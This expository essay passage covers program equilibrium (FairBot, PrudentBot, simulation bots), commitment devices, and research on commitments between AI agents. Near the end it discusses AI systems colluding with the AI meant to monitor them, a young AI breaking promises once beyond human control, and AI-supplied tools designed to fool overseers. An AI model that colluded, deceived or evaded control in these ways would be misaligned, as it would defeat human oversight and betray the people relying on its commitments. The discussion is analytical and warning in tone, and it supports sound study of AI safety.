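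Computer programs avoid this problem because a program can respond to another program's text instead of to what that program does. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other before acting. Tennenholtz took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

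Players in this setting have strong binding, and each can check that the other has it. Once a player submits a program, the program determines what he does, and he cannot reconsider.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose Anna and Ben play an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the exchange game's payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 and 0 if only one defects). Each submits this program:

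*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Ben submits anything else, the texts no longer match and Anna's program defects. Ben then gets 1 if his new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so he has no reason to switch, and neither has Anna. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. Ben can never collect the 4, because any program that tried to take it would differ from Anna's. (Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.)

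Ben's beliefs about his own program don't affect whether Anna's program cooperates. If he sincerely thinks his program will cooperate but has made a typing error, Anna's program finds the difference and defects. Her program reads the code that determines Ben's move, whereas the driver in Parfit's desert could check only whether the traveller meant what he said.

But this program examines only the text. If Ben adds a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, the two programs still follow the same rule. But their texts differ, so both defect and each player gets 1. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) warn that a population of such programs would be like a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance.

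In Chicken, a stray comment in the code would do more damage. Two drivers could submit programs that swerve if the other program is identical and go straight otherwise. Both would then swerve and get 3, and a driver who switched to any other program would get at most 1. But if the programs differed by even one comment, both cars would go straight and crash.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

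A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. If both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues' solution, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it, and the most anyone can get against it is 3.

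Two FairBots also cooperate when they meet each other, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so both might seem likely to find no proof and defect. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement P, if the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they also prove P.

The argument for the theorem uses a sentence L, expressible in arithmetic, that amounts to "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. Then the axioms also prove that L has a proof, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By assumption, if P has a proof, P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true. This conclusion is L itself, so L now has a proof, and P follows.

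Let A be the statement that Anna's FairBot cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's cooperates with Anna's. The proof that they cooperate has five steps.

1. If A has a proof, then B is true, because Ben's program cooperates when it can prove that Anna's will. In the same way, if B has a proof, then A is true.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each.
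4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The steps depend on what the programs do, not on how their code looks, so two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

A real program cannot search forever, but the result also holds for searches with a large enough length limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves results for such programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

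They also settled what happens when a length-limited FairBot meets a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Their argument swaps the labels "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. The proof system treats the two labels alike, so the swap turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite acts when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and gets 4, while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

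Two FairBots cooperate, so the same swap shows that two trusting programs defect against each other if their search limits are high enough. Trusting the other program therefore produces less cooperation here than requiring proof of cooperation.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators.

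### Cooperating by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simpler program that can run the other program without looping forever. With a small probability e, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how it would act against this one, and copies the result. When two such programs meet, they can start a chain of nested runs, but eventually one cooperates without running the other and the chain ends. If e is 0.05, the chain is 20 runs long on average.

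Let c be the chance that either of them cooperates. Then

c = e + (1 − e)c, so c = 1.

They always cooperate, because every chain ends in cooperation and each program along it copies the next.

To see whether Ben could gain by submitting something else, suppose his program cooperates with Anna's with probability p. Hers then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p, and his average payoff is

1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)p.

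Ben's expected payoff rises with p whenever e is below 2/3. If e is 0.05, he gets 1.15 on average by always defecting and 3 by always cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the program's outright cooperation corresponding to tit for tat's cooperative first move. The program copies within a single game, so the players don't have to meet again.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that rely on proofs. This matters because two programmers who have not spoken to each other may choose different methods.

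Simulation has limits too. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper et al. (2025) found that programs that simulate each other cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, unless they share a source of random numbers. But Cooper et al. also note that simulation needs only a program that runs, whereas it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

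### How much conditional commitments can achieve

Programs are one kind of conditional commitment. Kalai and colleagues also give the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the couple's payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does. If both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

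The commitment folk theorem covers any game with two players and finitely many options. A player's floor is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them. For any such game, some set of conditional commitments makes every achievable pair of average payoffs an equilibrium outcome, as long as both players get at least their floors. Each player can still play the original game without making a commitment.

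In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the floor is 1 for each player, so mutual cooperation qualifies. Mutual swerving also qualifies in Chicken, where the floor is again 1 and each driver gets 3 if both swerve.

Some agreements need a shared lottery. Suppose two players get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The fairest good agreement is to choose the lone fighter by lot, which gives each player an average of 5. Programs that randomise separately cannot give both players an average above 3.125.

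Kalai and colleagues' devices run the lottery themselves. Each player names a plan and picks a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot bias the draw. If the plans differ, each device holds the other player to their floor.

The theorem allows so many outcomes that it predicts little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it allows payoffs of 3 each, 1 each, or a lottery that gives Anna about 3.67 on average and leaves Ben with 1. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, who have a deal only if both sign the same one. They expect the buyer and seller to agree on a contract by talking. But Anna and Ben prefer different contracts, and each could refuse to sign any but their own favourite,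 as in Chicken.

The theorem also assumes that players know each other's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends it to players with private information, but only for agreements in which nobody can gain by acting as if their information were different. This condition can exclude the most efficient agreements. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* recovers some of them by letting players commit to reveal what they know only if certain conditions are met.

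Finally, players must be able to see each other's commitments. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what their program does without the other's program detecting it, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer an equilibrium. Ben could swap his program for one that looks the same but defects.

Programs can cooperate without full access to each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only a number measuring how different the two programs are, and cooperates if that number is low enough. A player who sets a stricter limit to defect more often makes the two programs less alike, so the other program defects more often too. This can be enough to support full cooperation.

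### Kinds of commitment

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) classifies commitments as unilateral or multilateral and as unconditional or conditional. A party can make a unilateral commitment alone, while a multilateral one needs several parties to agree. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | A driver throws away her steering wheel | The second mover binds himself to return any help he gets |
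| Multilateral | Two farmers sign a contract to work at both harvests | Two farmers sign a contract under which the second owes help only if the first has given it |

FairBot is a unilateral, conditional commitment. Each player submits it without asking the other, and they cooperate because the two conditions fit together.

Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as devices for making commitments. In their traffic example, a self-driving car might make room for another to cross several lanes, but only if the other commits to moving on and not staying in front of it.

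### How close real systems come

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, artificial agents learn by trial and error when to commit. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan is binding only if all agents commit; otherwise, each chooses freely. An agent can therefore commit to cooperating without the risk of being the only one bound. These agents earned more in several social dilemmas than agents trained by rival methods. But the simulated environment enforced every agreed plan, so the experiments tested whether agents can learn to use strong binding, not how they might obtain it.

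Blockchains are one possible source. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single one can alter it. It can store programs, called smart contracts, that anyone can read and that run as written, much like the programs on Tennenholtz's shared computer.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, most of whom worked for blockchain organisations, describe several weaknesses of these devices in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023). Whoever decides the order of transactions can see other people's commitments first and insert a profitable transaction just before or after them. A contract also depends on the information people give it, which may be false.

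It is also hard to check that a program ran correctly. A cryptographic proof can show this, but in 2023 it made even fairly small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most systems instead watched for cheating and penalised it afterwards. This is only partial binding, and it fails when the gain from cheating exceeds the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance, causing a $20 million loss.

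Secure hardware can show that the program someone has read is the one that is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes chips with a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter. The chip can certify that specific code is running there. This slows programs only slightly, by at most about 7 per cent for language models on one recent type of chip. Attackers have found ways to extract secrets from such chips, for example by measuring how long operations take.

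Schlegel and Sun point out that this hardware would let an artificial agent commit to forgetting. The buyer of a secret wants to inspect it before paying, but once he has seen it he no longer needs to buy it. An agent inside a sealed chip could inspect the secret for him, and the chip would erase the secret if he decided not to buy. A person can't reliably make the same commitment, because he may remember what he read even if he sincerely promised to forget it.

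A certificate identifies a program but does not show how it will behave. Two parties who run the same neural network on certified chips could follow the rule of cooperating with an exact copy. To follow FairBot's rule, they would have to prove what the network will do, and nobody can generally do that for large networks.

Language models may offer a substitute for proof, since they can read code and judge what it is likely to do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and still 84 per cent when the researchers replaced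 every name in the code with meaningless text.

Language-model agents then wrote programs to play against each other, ten rounds at a time. Before each new match, the agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match, and later programs relied more on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple versions of tit for tat.

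Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated evolution among agents told to cooperate, agents told to deceive and agents told only to maximise their score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population told to cooperate and one told to deceive were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over. Repetition alone can sustain cooperation, so these experiments don't show how much reading each other's code contributed to it.

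Other researchers have let agents write contracts. In *CoopEval* (2026), each agent proposes a contract or a mediator, and the agents vote to choose one. According to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), contracts and mediation worked particularly well among capable models. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain while moving towards a goal, in a game where agents often have to give something up before they benefit from cooperating. Contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Some of these contracts became code, while others stayed in everyday language and needed interpreting later, which leaves more room for dispute.

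More cooperation between AI systems isn't always good for other people. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. They present this as a warning, because developers sometimes use one AI system to check another, and the two might collude.

### Commitments between more advanced systems

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how AI systems far more capable than people might make credible commitments to each other. They might read each other's code, as in program equilibrium, but systems that grow out of current methods may be as hard to read as brains. A much more powerful arbitrator could examine them all, though running it might cost more than the agreements are worth. If no arbitrator exists, two systems that don't trust each other could rely on a third that both trust.

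Simple automatic devices are easier to check but inflexible, and a clever system might arrange its surroundings to get around them. A system could also delegate to an agent with different goals, but others would then need to verify the agent. Repeated dealings and punishment also help, although a system planning for the very long term might behave honestly until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

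Leskelä expects promises to be easier to verify than threats, because someone who stands to gain from a promise will help to check it, while the target of a threat has good reason not to listen.

Leskelä defines commitment ability as the ability to get others to predict one's actions as one predicts them oneself. A weak binder can have this ability, because he convinces others of exactly what he believes about himself. Leskelä accepts that a system may be wrong about itself, but hopes that such errors will be small. They may not be small if the system is about to become much more intelligent.

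### Promises that a superintelligence made while weak

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a young AI that people could still shut down. The AI offers to share the universe's resources with people if they let it grow into a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human. In the exchange game's terms, people would have to help first. The essay predicts that the AI would break its promise, because it probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake and nobody could punish it once it was powerful enough.

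The essay adds that the deal would fail even if the AI could bind itself, because people could not tell whether it had. The AI might be lying, or it might sincerely expect to keep its promise and be wrong about what it will do when it is far more intelligent. In the second case, it would be a weak binder. The essay compares this to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at age four.

One reply is that an AI might come to value keeping its commitments, and Leskelä suggests that a system's history could provide some evidence of this. According to the essay, though, even an AI trained to keep deals would end up valuing something that only resembled promise-keeping. This prediction is about systems that nobody has built yet, and it could be wrong. But before relying on an AI's commitments, people would still have to know that the prediction was wrong about that particular AI.

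They would not need to be certain, but they would need more than the one-in-three chance that is enough in the exchange game. If the gain is still 2 but the loss is 100, Coleman's rule requires a chance above 98 per cent. A deal in which people could lose everything would require even more confidence.

Better tools for reading AI systems could provide that confidence. According to the essay, two superintelligences that could read each other's minds could make reliable deals, much as two FairBots cooperate. People could do the same if they could work out how a young AI would think once it matured, but they probably couldn't learn this from the AI itself, because any tools it supplied might be mistaken or designed to fool them. Leskelä suggests that AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read so that they could make more deals. However, a system could secretly change something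 in its surroundings before redesigning itself.

People could also avoid relying on the later superintelligence by making only deals that the AI must complete while it is still weak. The essay accepts that weaker AIs may keep their promises. Its argument concerns promises that come due after the AI is beyond human control.
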